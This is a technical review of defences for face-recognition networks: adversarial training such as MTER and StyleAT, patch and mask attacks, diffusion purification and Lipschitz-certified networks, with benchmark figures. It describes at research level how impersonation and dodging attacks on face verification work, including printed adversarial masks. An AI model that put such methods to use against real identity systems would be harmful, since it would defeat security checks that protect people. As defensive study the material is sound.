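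Recent work has mostly looked for ways to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. Kilany and Mahfouz name two newer variants, Adversarial Weight Perturbation and Feature-Denoising FaceNet, that lose less clean accuracy. *StyleAT* (2026) fine-tunes pretrained networks and uses fast attacks with few steps. *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* (2026) applies a single-step attack to the inputs of a face generator and trains on the resulting faces. Its largest training set has 423,000 images, half real CASIA photographs and half generated, and is slightly smaller than the full CASIA collection that Yang and colleagues used. Adversarial training on several million real faces, with TAR reported at a strict threshold, would show how much of the damage in the RobFR networks comes from the method and how much from the limited scale at which researchers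 have been able to run it.

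## Adversarial training designed to preserve ordinary accuracy

RobFR's retrained ArcFace lost about twelve points of accuracy on LFW. Zhong and Deng (2019) reported almost no loss with MTER, the method described in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*. Their fine-tuned ArcFace networks still scored 99.5% to 99.8% on LFW, and far fewer impersonation attacks succeeded against them. MTER probably treats genuine users better than RobFR's training did, but how much better is uncertain because the tests used short attacks and the paper has no table of TAR at a strict threshold.

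### Attacking the embedding

In PGD-AT, the attack during training tries to get a face misnamed, whereas a real attacker tries to move one embedding towards another. MTER trains on the real attacker's problem. Take a photograph $x_s$ of one person (the source) and a photograph $x_t$ of somebody else (the target), and let $E$ be the embedding scaled to length one. The training attack looks for

$$\Delta=\arg\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\ \|E(x_s+\Delta)-E(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

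The attack doesn't use people's names, so it works the same way whether the training set has ten thousand people or a million. It starts from the unaltered photograph, and each step changes every pixel value by 1 out of 255, following the sign of the gradient. The number of steps is the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, rounded down, which gives six steps for a budget of 5 and twelve for a budget of 10. A version that needs less computation takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

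Attacks on the embedding also tend to be stronger. Zhong and Deng tested both kinds of attack on an undefended ArcFace network trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Attacking the predicted name produced their chosen name in 69.2% of cases, while attacking the embedding with the same budget succeeded every time.

### The triplet penalty

Once the attack has found $\Delta$, there are three embeddings to compare: the source, the attacked source and the target. MTER penalises the network unless the attacked source stays closer to its own original than to the target, by a margin $m$:

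$$R=\frac1K\sum\max\Big(0,\ m+\|E(x_s+\Delta)-E(x_s)\|_2^2-\|E(x_s+\Delta)-E(x_t)\|_2^2\Big),$$

where $K$ is the batch size. Because the embeddings have length one, the penalty disappears when the attacked image's cosine with its own original exceeds its cosine with the target by at least $m/2$.

Suppose that two strangers' embeddings are at right angles and the attack pushes the source straight towards the target. With a margin $m$ of 0.2, the source can move up to 41 degrees without any penalty, and with a margin of 1.4 it can move 15 degrees. If the match threshold is 74 degrees, as in RobFR's ordinary ArcFace network, the attacker needs to move it 16 degrees. A margin of 1.4 would therefore just about stop the attack if the network fully satisfied it, while a margin of 0.2 would allow far more movement than the attacker needs. Zhong and Deng used 0.2 for networks trained on CASIA, 1.2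 for VGGFace2 (3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people) and 1.4 for MS1M, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 3.8 million photographs of 85,164 people.

A network that mapped every face to the same point would reduce the stability term in TRADES to zero, but it would still have a penalty of $m$ on every triplet, because all the distances would be zero. The defence therefore helps to keep strangers apart, so this does not depend entirely on the naming loss.

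Training still minimises the ArcFace naming loss, with $R$ added. It starts from a trained ArcFace network and usually converges within three passes through the data. At the start of each pass, the people are randomly split into two halves, sources and targets. The attack always runs against the network's current weights.

In tests on handwritten digits, a larger margin made a small network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images, and had little effect on a larger network. Zhong and Deng therefore recommend a larger margin for small networks if their developers will accept slightly lower accuracy.

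### Hit rates and accuracy

Zhong and Deng measured protection by altering each of the 13,233 photographs in LFW to impersonate each of five chosen people, about 66,000 attempts per network. They set each network's threshold to give a FAR of 0.1% on LFW and counted an attempt as successful if the network matched the altered photograph to the target person. This is better practice than testing attacks at the threshold that gives the best accuracy.

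They compared MTER with ordinary ArcFace and with a version they fine-tuned on the same kind of attacked photographs but without the triplet penalty ("plain" in the table). YTF is YouTube Faces, a benchmark of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people.

| Training set | Training | Hits, one step, budget 10 | Hits, iterative, budget 5 | Hits, iterative, budget 10 | LFW | YTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA | ArcFace | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
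| CASIA | ArcFace + plain | 5.1% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| CASIA | ArcFace + MTER | 2.0% | 3.5% | 27.4% | 99.5% | 94.8% |
| VGGFace2 | ArcFace | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| VGGFace2 | ArcFace + plain | 3.1% | 5.5% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| VGGFace2 | ArcFace + MTER | 4.6% | 6.1% | 35.6% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| MS1M | ArcFace | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| MS1M | ArcFace + plain | 45.4% | 20.1% | 62.6% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
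| MS1M | ArcFace + MTER | 4.1% | 7.9% | 61.4% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| MS1M, then VGGFace2 | ArcFace + MTER | 9.6% | 6.2% | 19.5% | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Against the iterative attack with the smaller budget, training on attacked embeddings provides most of the protection on all three training sets. The triplet penalty matters more at the larger budget, where it cut the hit rate by 22 points on CASIA and 28 on VGGFace2. It made almost no difference at the larger budget on MS1M, even though the network trained on MS1M had the largest margin.

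A network trained on MS1M and then fine-tuned with MTER on VGGFace2 gave the best result at the larger budget. Zhong and Deng recommend this approach of fine-tuning on a large collection with fewer people. It may help because VGGFace2 has about 360 photographs of each person, compared with about 45 in MS1M.

All these attacks are impersonations, and the paper does not test dodging on faces. The penalty only discourages movement towards another person's photograph, so it may do less to stop an attacker trying to avoid a match with their own.

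Zhong and Deng acknowledge that accuracy fell slightly and that the method may sacrifice some recognition performance for robustness. On these figures, accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points on LFW and 0.8 on YTF.

### Why clean and attacked images mix badly

MTER trains on clean and attacked photographs together, whereas PGD-AT uses only attacked ones. Separate research, mostly on object recognition, has studied how this mixture affects a network, focusing on batch normalisation, a layer found in most image networks. During training, the layer takes each internal feature, subtracts its average over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, it uses stored averages in place of the batch statistics.

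Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that attacked images produce features with larger means and variances than clean ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. Normalising with those values gives the clean images a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, instead of 0 and 1. The later layers then receive features normalised with statistics that fit neither kind of image.

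To preserve ordinary accuracy, a network can use separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and attacked batches while sharing all its other weights. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) tested this method, called AdvProp, on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. An ordinary 50-layer network classified 76.7% of clean images correctly. Adding attacked images to its training lowered that figure by 3.2 points with shared normalisation but raised it by 0.4 points with separate normalisation. AdvProp discards the layers for attacked images at test time because it is designed to improve accuracy, not to defend against attacks.

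That experiment used mild attacks, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Earlier work that found only losses in accuracy used 16/255, and Xie and colleagues suggest that weaker attacks made the problem easier. Their smallest network did best with a limit of 1/255.

### MDProp and its tests on birds, cars and products

Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2022), in *Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples*, carried the idea over to networks that compute embeddings. Their method, MDProp, attacks the embedding much as MTER does, and adds a second kind of attack that pulls one image towards several other classes at once:

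$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x_j)\|_p .$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ show $T$ different classes. The resulting image tends to lie where those classes overlap in the embedding space, and training on it with its correct label pushes the classes apart. The full method has three sets of normalisation layers, one each for clean images, single-target attacks and multi-target attacks. Only the clean set is used after training.

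Singh and colleagues tested image retrieval on photographs of birds, cars and products for sale online, not faces. They scored it by Recall@1, the share of images whose nearest neighbour in the test set belongs to the same class. The table gives their results with the ArcFace loss.

| Training | Birds, clean | Birds, attacked | Cars, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 38.5% | 79.2% |
| Clean and attacked images, shared normalisation | 60.2% | 39.4% | 76.4% |
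| Two separate sets (AdvProp for embeddings) | 63.2% | 51.2% | 79.6% |
| Three separate sets (MDProp) | 64.1% | 51.9% | 82.0% |

The second and third rows differ only in the normalisation, so the comparison isolates its effect. Separate normalisation turned a drop of two to three points on clean images into a small gain, and it added twelve points under attack on birds. On products, with a different loss function, two separate normalisation sets lowered clean recall from 78.1% to 77.4%, and MDProp raised it only to 78.7%. Of the three collections, the product one is most like a face collection, with 22,634 classes and about five images in each. Singh and colleagues suspect that with so many classes the attack's targets are often unhelpful, and the same could happen with tens of thousands of people.

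Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation but not on the benefit. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) showed that a network can use the same averages and standard deviations for clean and attacked images, as long as each kind has its own learned scale and offset. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) found the same, and proposed that the two kinds of image are better seen as two tasks than as two sources of data. If so, the invented feature above describes a real effect but not the main problem.

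With separate normalisation, a face system must also choose which set to use without knowing whether an incoming photograph has been attacked. Xie and Yuille got ordinary accuracy with the clean set and strong robustness with the attacked set. MDProp always uses the clean set, and its robustness figures in the table are for a small budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues also report gains over ordinary training at ten times that budget. Whether the clean set would protect a face network as well is untested.

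### How hard were the attacks on MTER?

At face value, MTER on CASIA protects about as well as RobFR's ArcFace-AT, without the twelve-point loss in ordinary accuracy. With an attack budget of 10, 27.4% of impersonations succeeded against MTER, while half succeeded against ArcFace-AT at 11.42 steps and a looser threshold. That would be a remarkable improvement, but there is good reason to doubt that all of it is real.

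The iterative attack took twelve steps of size one, with a limit of ten, so a pixel that moved the wrong way twice could no longer reach the limit. The attack also had no random starting points. Hit rates were still rising steeply with the attack budget. On MS1M, doubling the budget raised them from 7.9% to 61.4%.

Xie and Yuille found that short attacks overstate the robustness of networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. On ImageNet, under a 2,000-step attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255, a network trained only on attacked images kept 39.2% accuracy, while one trained on the mixture kept 20.9%. The mixed network's accuracy kept falling as the attack lengthened, while the other's levelled off. Adding a term that draws each attacked image's output towards the clean one's, much as MTER's penalty does, raised the mixed network's accuracy only to 23.0%. These results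 are for objects rather than faces, and MTER's margin might help where that term did not. But some of MTER's apparent advantage over ArcFace-AT could easily disappear under a longer attack, which would be simple to test because Zhong and Deng released their code.

Attacks on internal features are another useful check. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) added ArcFace-style normalisation and a margin to PGD training on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.75% to 86.19%, and accuracy under a 500-step PGD attack rose from 51.63% to 57.59%. But accuracy under an attack on the features rose only from 52.38% to 52.88%.

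In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) used their own networks to alter 4,069 LFW photographs, then tested other networks on them in a black-box setting. An undefended ArcFace network's accuracy fell from 99.78% on the original photographs to 54.15% on the altered ones. One trained on embedding-level attacks, without the triplet penalty, scored 99.62% and 82.17%. Zhong and Deng chose the defended networks to keep LFW accuracy at 99% or above, which partly explains the small loss on the original photographs.

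### What LFW could not show

By 2020, Zhong and Deng were describing LFW performance as saturated. A change of 0.1 percentage points is six of the benchmark's 6,000 pairs, and chance alone moves a score of 99.5% by about five pairs. With CASIA as the training set, MTER left LFW accuracy at 99.5%, but the error rate on YTF rose by nearly a fifth, from 4.4% to 5.2%.

The TAR at a FAR of 0.1% would be more informative. Zhong and Deng must have had it, because they used the same curves to set their attack thresholds, but they published the curves only as a graph. The LFW accuracies make a collapse like RobFR's very unlikely on easy photographs. On the harder pictures in YTF, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 94.8%, which under the equal-width normal model corresponds to a fall in TAR from about 63% to 56%. These TAR estimates are rough, but the published accuracies are compatible with a loss of several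 points among genuine users. For the MS1M network, the equivalent loss is about one point.

The area under the curve of TAR against FAR hides rejections of genuine users even more thoroughly. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) reported this measure for adversarial training against patches and printed eyeglasses. The training raised the area substantially under the eyeglasses attack, from 0.590 to 0.868, and barely changed it on clean photographs, where it went from 0.977 to 0.978. But FARs below 0.1% occupy only a thousandth of the curve's width, so a network could refuse every genuine user at those settings and lose at most 0.001 of the area.

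### Newer work

Recent face recognition research uses parts of these methods but has not settled how they affect genuine users. *StyleAT* also uses triplet losses, mainly to defend against edits to a face's appearance. *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis* aims, like AdvProp, to improve recognition, and states that resisting malicious changes is not a goal.

Outside face recognition, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) restricts the training attack so it cannot erase the meaningful parts of an image. Clean accuracy improved on general and fine-grained object classes, and robustness held steady or improved. On a face, these parts are presumably the eyes, nose and mouth. A real attacker can alter them, so the method would need testing against attacks on those regions.

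## StyleAT: training against changes of age, pose and accessories

The RobFR networks and MTER were trained on attacks that change each pixel value by a few steps. But anyone who uploads a photograph can also change it visibly, such as by ageing the face, turning the head or adding glasses. *StyleAT*, published by Ben Shapira, Roi Cohen and colleagues in September 2026, defends against such edits by fine-tuning a face network with ResNet, a common convolutional architecture, on edited faces. Under a medium-strength attack, the network's TAR on LFW rose from 70.8% to 84.3%, and on unedited photographs it rose from 99.1% to 99.5%. The increase on unedited photographs amounts to one pair, at a FAR of 1%, so it doesn't show how many genuine users a strict system would refuse.

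### Why training on faint noise misses visible changes

Adversarial training on pixel noise keeps the embedding stable only when the change to each pixel stays within a set limit. Glasses exceed that limit by turning thousands of pixels from skin colour to black, and ageing does so through broad changes to the skin, hair and shape of the face.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested how well training on PGD noise protects a face recognition network against adversarial eyeglass frames. They fine-tuned VGGFace, an older face network, to recognise ten celebrities, and trained further versions on PGD noise. The attack used gradients to choose the colours of an eyeglass frame covering 6.5% of the image. Under a strong attack of this kind, even the most resistant noise-trained version identified fewer than 40% of the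 faces correctly. Without an attack, it identified fewer than 70% correctly.

Training on noise made one version of the network more vulnerable to small square patches. This version, trained on noise that grew in stages to 16/255, correctly identified 73.6% of faces under PGD noise of 8/255, while the ordinary network identified none. But with a patch covering 5% of the image, it identified 48.3%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary network. With patches covering 15% of the image or more, the noise-trained version did slightly better, but both did badly.

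### Training on patches, and the masks that got past it

Wu and colleagues trained on patches instead, a method they call defence against occlusion attacks (DOA). For each training photograph, the developer slides a grey rectangle about a tenth the size of the image over the face, finds the position that raises the loss most, and runs PGD inside the rectangle with a very large budget. The network then learns to identify the person despite the patch.

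DOA worked well against patches. When a patch covered 15% of the image, the best version still identified 97.2% of faces, compared with 19.4% for the ordinary network. On the 470 clean test photographs, the four versions made between one and seven more mistakes than the ordinary network, whose accuracy was 98.94%. But the networks were choosing among ten known people, which requires no match threshold, so these figures are weak evidence about strangers or false accepts. DOA did not protect against faint noise over the whole image.

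Two years later, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, retrained five networks with DOA and attacked them with patterned face masks. Fine detail does not print well on cloth, so their attack optimised a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours and warped it to fit the lower face. The masks defeated four of the five retrained networks on more than 70% of the test photographs. On the fifth, FaceNet, DOA cut the mask attack's success rate from 100% to 24%, but protected much less well against glasses and stickers. DOA probably failed on the other four because a mask covers far more of the face than the rectangle used in training. The test used one photograph each of 100 people, all of whom were in the training data.

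These were digital simulations, but physical masks also work. For *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Zolfi and colleagues printed a pattern on paper and fabric masks and asked 30 people to wear them. Recognition accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with the paper masks and 4.61% with the fabric ones, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023).

*RADAP* (2023), a later paper on a rival defence that locates patches in the image, tested DOA on a small network called MobileFaceNet. The network scored 80.07% on clean photographs with DOA and 94.01% with the rival defence. Adversarial glasses designed with DOA in mind cut its accuracy to 3.15%. Researchers may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own, but the loss of accuracy for genuine users is much larger here than the one Wu and colleagues found on ten people.

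### How BoundStyle edits a face

Training on edited faces requires an attack that produces the edits quickly. Shapira and colleagues built one called BoundStyle. It uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers called latent codes. Small changes to a code alter the whole face coherently, for instance by making it older or turning it.

The attacker first has to find a code that reproduces the photograph. An encoder network makes a first guess, gradient steps refine it, and a final step adjusts the generator itself until the match is close. Let $l$ be the resulting code, $G$ the generator, $C$ the cropping and alignment step, $F$ the face network and $x_e$ the stored photograph of the same person. BoundStyle looks for

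$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\ \cos\big(F(C(G(l+\delta))),\,F(C(x_e))\big).$$

The search works like PGD, except that it changes the code instead of the pixels, and the budget $\beta$ limits the overall length of $\delta$. The full attack takes 30 steps and about eight seconds per photograph.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, had already searched StyleGAN's latent space for such edits. They moved only along five named directions (pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses), with a separate limit for each. BoundStyle can move in any direction. When Shapira and colleagues analysed its edits, the five main directions were ageing; lighting and nose shape; a younger look; head pose; and face width. Accessories were not among them, so the training may protect less against glasses than against ageing.

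An edit is a fair test of face recognition only if it leaves the person recognisable. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged about 85% of unedited pairs correctly. When BoundStyle had edited one photograph in a same-person pair, they recognised the person 64.8% of the time at a budget of 1, 48.2% at 2 and 33.2% at 3.

It is therefore debatable what the network should do at the larger budgets. A watch-list search should still find someone who has disguised a photograph, but a bank could reasonably refuse a picture that most people would take for someone else. A network that learns to ignore large changes to a face may also start to ignore real differences between similar-looking strangers, which would make it more likely to accept impostors.

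### Three losses and four days of training

StyleAT starts from a network that already recognises faces well and fine-tunes it on 52,269 pairs of photographs from MS-Celeb-1M. For each pair it uses three versions of the first photograph:

- the original;
- a version edited by a short BoundStyle attack, with three steps and a budget of 3;
- the edited version with pixel noise on top, from two PGD steps and a budget of 24/255.

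Each version serves in turn as the anchor $a$ of a triplet loss. The positive $p$ is the other photograph of the same person, and the negative $n$ shows somebody else. With $s$ for the cosine between two embeddings and a small margin $\mu$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\ s(n,a)-s(p,a)+\mu\big).$$

As with MTER's penalty, the loss is zero once the margin is met, and most strangers are so unlike the anchor that they already meet it and would contribute nothing to training. The developer therefore uses the hardest negative, the stranger in the current batch whose embedding is closest to the anchor's, and picks it after the attack has moved the anchor's embedding. MTER instead compared the attacked photograph with the randomly chosen stranger that the attack had targeted.

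The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{edited}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{edited+noise}},\qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=1.$$

The weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for ResNet, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG, a second convolutional architecture. The best balance evidently depends on the network, so a developer would have to search again for each new one.

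The noise term is meant to counter another attack, *DiffPrivate*, which Le and Carlsson (2025) designed as a privacy tool for people who post photographs online. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step, to alter the face. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate also leaves faint high-frequency noise, which helps the attack succeed. Adding the noise term raised the TAR under the strongest DiffPrivate attack from 38.0% to 47.2% and changed the results against BoundStyle by at most about one percentage point.

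One training run took about four days on eight graphics processors, or 32 processor-days. Finding the latent codes and adjusting the generator took another nine processor-days, but this is done only once for the whole training set. DiffPrivate takes about 79 seconds per photograph, so running it in full on every training pair for the same eight passes would take more than a year on one processor. After training, the defence adds no computation when the system compares two faces.

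### How much protection it gave

Shapira and colleagues tested dodging on 216 genuine pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, another collection of celebrity photographs. The attacker knew the defended network. The table gives the TAR for ResNet, with the threshold set for a FAR of 1% on clean LFW photographs. The DiffPrivate column gives results for the largest of six budgets.

| Test set | Training | Clean | BoundStyle, budget 1 | BoundStyle, budget 2 | BoundStyle, budget 3 | DiffPrivate, budget 6 |
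|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary | 99.1% | 93.5% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| LFW | DOA | 99.1% | 94.9% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| LFW | StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 47.2% |
| VGG-Face | Ordinary | 100.0% | 84.0% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| VGG-Face | DOA | 99.4% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.9% | 16.1% |
| VGG-Face | StyleAT | 100.0% | 88.5% | 65.4% | 35.3% | 18.1% |

On LFW the gain at a budget of 2 is 29 pairs out of 216, too many to be due to chance. At a budget of 3, the attack still succeeds against the defended network about half the time. The gains on VGG-Face are smaller, with nine pairs out of 156 at a budget of 2 and one pair at a budget of 3. The confidence intervals for StyleAT and the ordinary network overlap at every budget on VGG-Face. Checking for overlap is a strict way to compare two networks tested on the same photographs, but VGG-Face alone is weak evidence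 for the defence. At a budget of 2, RepVGG also gained more on LFW, where it rose from 69.4% to 84.7%, than on VGG-Face, where it rose from 60.3% to 69.9%.

DOA made the network more vulnerable to BoundStyle at most budgets but helped against DiffPrivate on LFW. Shapira and colleagues treat DOA as a stand-in for training on pixel noise alone, and conclude that such training does not protect against edits. Their conclusion is plausible, but DOA is a poor stand-in because Wu and colleagues had found that it gives no resistance to noise over the whole image.

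The protection looks much better when the attacker does not know about the defence. On LFW, the StyleAT version of RepVGG had a TAR of 88.9% against edits that DiffPrivate made, at the largest budget, to attack the ordinary version. Its TAR was 50.0% when the attacker targeted the StyleAT version itself.

Even 50.0% may be too high, because a defended network can take more attack steps to break than an ordinary one, as the ImageNet tests of mixed clean and adversarial training showed. Thirty steps of BoundStyle were enough on the ordinary ResNet, where extending the attack to 50 steps lowered the TAR by less than a point. The tests also leave out impersonation, which matters more to a payment service than dodging does.

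### A clean result that rests on one pair

On unedited LFW photographs, the ordinary ResNet network accepted 214 of the 216 genuine pairs and the StyleAT version accepted 215. Shapira and colleagues write that StyleAT maintains or roughly improves accuracy on unedited photographs, but a difference of one pair is too small to show an improvement. With StyleAT, RepVGG accepted one more genuine pair on LFW and one fewer on VGG-Face, where the share accepted fell from 100.0% to 99.4%. DOA lowered that share on VGG-Face by 0.6 points for ResNet (one pair) and 1.3 points for RepVGG (two pairs).

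The result does rule out a drop in accepted genuine pairs as large as the one in the RobFR networks. PGD-Arc accepted only 84% of genuine pairs, even at a looser threshold than StyleAT's. StyleAT could do better because it starts from a trained network, keeps a separate loss for clean photographs and uses very short attacks. Its tests cover only the two kinds of edit, so they don't show whether it resists faint noise as well as the RobFR networks do.

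There could still be a loss of a few points at a stricter threshold. Under the equal-width normal model, a TAR of 99.1% at a FAR of 1% corresponds to about 94.5% at a FAR of 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the ordinary network extends down to 97.7%, which corresponds to about 89%. The model's estimates have been too low for real face networks, so the true figures are probably higher. But two networks that differ by several points at 0.1% could easily look identical on 216 pairs at 1%.

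This matters more for StyleAT than for most defences, because StyleAT may bring lookalikes closer together. Its short training attack has a budget of 3, and at that budget participants recognised the person in only a third of the full attack's edits. If training on such edits raises impostor scores, the operator has to raise the threshold, and genuine users with poor photographs will be the first to fail. For VGG-Face, even the FAR is unknown, since the threshold came from LFW.

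The training might also help some genuine users, because a network that has learned to ignore artificial ageing could be better at matching a traveller with a ten-year-old passport photograph. AgeDB, which has pairs of photographs taken decades apart, would be a good dataset for testing this.

### DiffPure against two kinds of edit

A system could try to undo the edit instead of retraining the network. Shapira and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to a photograph and then removes it with a diffusion model, against attackers who did not know it was in use. For ResNet, DiffPure raised the TAR under DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points, but lowered it under BoundStyle by up to 6.0 points compared with no defence. StyleAT did better than DiffPure against both attacks.

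The split makes sense if DiffPure mainly removes fine noise. DiffPrivate relies partly on such noise, so cleaning weakens it. BoundStyle produces a clean picture of a somewhat different face, for example the same man 20 years older. Wrinkles are a normal part of a face, so a diffusion model keeps them, and it may lose some of the detail that still identified him. Shapira and colleagues offer a related explanation, that DiffPure works when an attack's structure resembles the diffusion process.

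Le and Carlsson's own tests fit this account. They applied DiffPure to edited photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits. After cleaning, 35% of the DiffPrivate edits still prevented a match, compared with 60% of those from StyleAdv, an earlier attack that uses StyleGAN. DiffPure's advantage against diffusion-based edits may not last. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar et al., 2025) presents face edits designed to withstand this kind of cleaning.

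A system could also use a deepfake detector to reject any photograph that looks edited. Shapira and colleagues point out that many edits are harmless, and that the system would then reject genuine users who had only applied a beauty filter.

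## Face networks with guaranteed robustness

The protection figures for adversarial training, MTER and StyleAT were all measured against particular attacks, so a better attack could lower any of them. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a face network with provable robustness. For any pair of photographs, the operator can calculate a size of change below which no attack can alter the network's decision. In a July 2025 test at a FAR of 0.1%, this network accepted more genuine LFW pairs than any of the RobFR networks. However, the proof covers only small changes to pixel values, and in the same test attackers who generated a new face were usually accepted.

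### Deriving a certified radius

A network is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The size of the change $\delta$ is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose that the system measures the distance $d$ between a new photograph's embedding and a stored one, and accepts the pair if $d$ is below a threshold $t$. An attacker who changes the new photograph by $\delta$ moves its embedding by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the stored embedding then changes by no more than that. Flipping the decision requires a change in distance of $|t-d|$, so every attack smaller than

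$$R=\frac{|t-d|}{L}$$

must fail. This $R$ is the certified radius, and the formula is the same for dodging and impersonation. *LipSim* (2023) uses similar reasoning for a network that judges how alike two pictures look.

With $L=1$ and a threshold at a cosine of 0.231, the threshold distance is 1.24. A genuine pair with a cosine of 0.6 has a distance of 0.89, so its certified radius is 0.35. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 37,632 values of a 112 by 112 crop by $\epsilon$ is a total change of about $194\epsilon$. A radius of 0.35 therefore protects against attacks that change each value by up to 0.46 steps out of 255. This guarantee is nearly useless in practice, since RobFR trained against changes of up to eight steps.

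*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the equivalent result for classifiers, where the radius is the gap between the two highest class scores, divided by $\sqrt2L$. Face verification has no such scores because most of its users were not in the network's training set. Paik and colleagues therefore had to prove a separate result for angles between embeddings, and they describe it as the first guarantee for face recognition on people outside the training set.

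### Keeping the constant at one

Ordinary convolutional networks are Lipschitz too, but nobody knows their constants. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a simple upper bound, where a linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch a vector. If each of 22 layers could double a vector's length, the bound would be about four million, and the radius of 0.35 would shrink to almost zero. The true constant may be far smaller, but we can't assume that in a proof.

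Designers avoid this by restricting every layer to a constant of at most one, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below one too. Calculating a radius then takes only the ordinary pass through the network. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training, by contrast, only approximates the worst perturbation, so it can't guarantee robustness to attacks that weren't found during training.

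A network with a Lipschitz constant of one can't put two strangers' embeddings further apart than their photographs are in pixel values. It therefore can't amplify a faint difference in skin texture to separate two similar faces, as an ordinary network can. This limit probably explains much of its lower TAR.

### Why the embedding's length matters

Scaling embeddings to length one before comparing them can undo the guarantee. If the raw embedding has a length of 0.1, scaling it also makes any change perpendicular to it ten times larger.

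The radius therefore has to take the raw length into account. Let $f(x)$ now be the embedding before scaling, let $\theta$ be its angle to the stored embedding and let $\theta_\tau$ be the angle at the match threshold. To flip the decision, the attacker must turn the embedding through at least $|\theta_\tau-\theta|$. For a turn of less than 90 degrees, the shortest movement that achieves this has length

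$$R=\|f(x)\|_2\,\sin|\theta_\tau-\theta| ,$$

which is the certified radius when $L=1$. In the earlier example the two angles are 53.1 and 76.6 degrees, and the sine of the difference is 0.40. A raw embedding of length 1 gives a radius of 0.40, while one of length 10 gives 4.0, or just over five pixel steps.

Paik and colleagues likewise found that the radius is proportional to the length of the embedding and has an upper limit. Training a typical face recognition system with a standard method gave very small radii. This isn't surprising, because losses such as ArcFace compare only angles, so longer embeddings don't lower the loss. Paik and colleagues proposed a different training method, which they report gives large radii.

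A rough calculation shows why the length can't grow indefinitely. Suppose the crops of two strangers typically differ by 50 steps out of 255 at each pixel value (**an invented figure**), a total difference of about 38. If their raw embeddings have equal lengths and lie at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length. The network can't make this distance larger than 38, so the length can't exceed 27. Any other realistic figure would also lead to a limit.

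### How many genuine users it accepted

Kim and colleagues included the released version of this network in the same LFW test as the four RobFR networks. It is a custom 22-layer convolutional network trained on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with roughly ten times as many photographs as CASIA. Its training loss, ElasticFace-Cos+, is related to CosFace but varies the margin from image to image, giving larger margins to images far from their own person's centre.

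Four of the five people who ran the test had also written the 2024 paper, so the test was not independent. But their own network did not do well in it.

At a FAR of 0.1%, it accepted 83.97% of genuine pairs, compared with 13% to 52% for the adversarially trained networks. Some of this advantage may come from the larger training set. At its most accurate threshold, it accepted 94.80% of genuine pairs with a FAR of 3.2%, for an accuracy of 95.8%.

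Three ordinary open-source networks in the same study refused about 0.3% of genuine LFW pairs, with FARs of at most 0.07%. The network with the guarantee refused 16%, around fifty times as many, at a slightly looser setting. Its accuracy was only about four percentage points lower.

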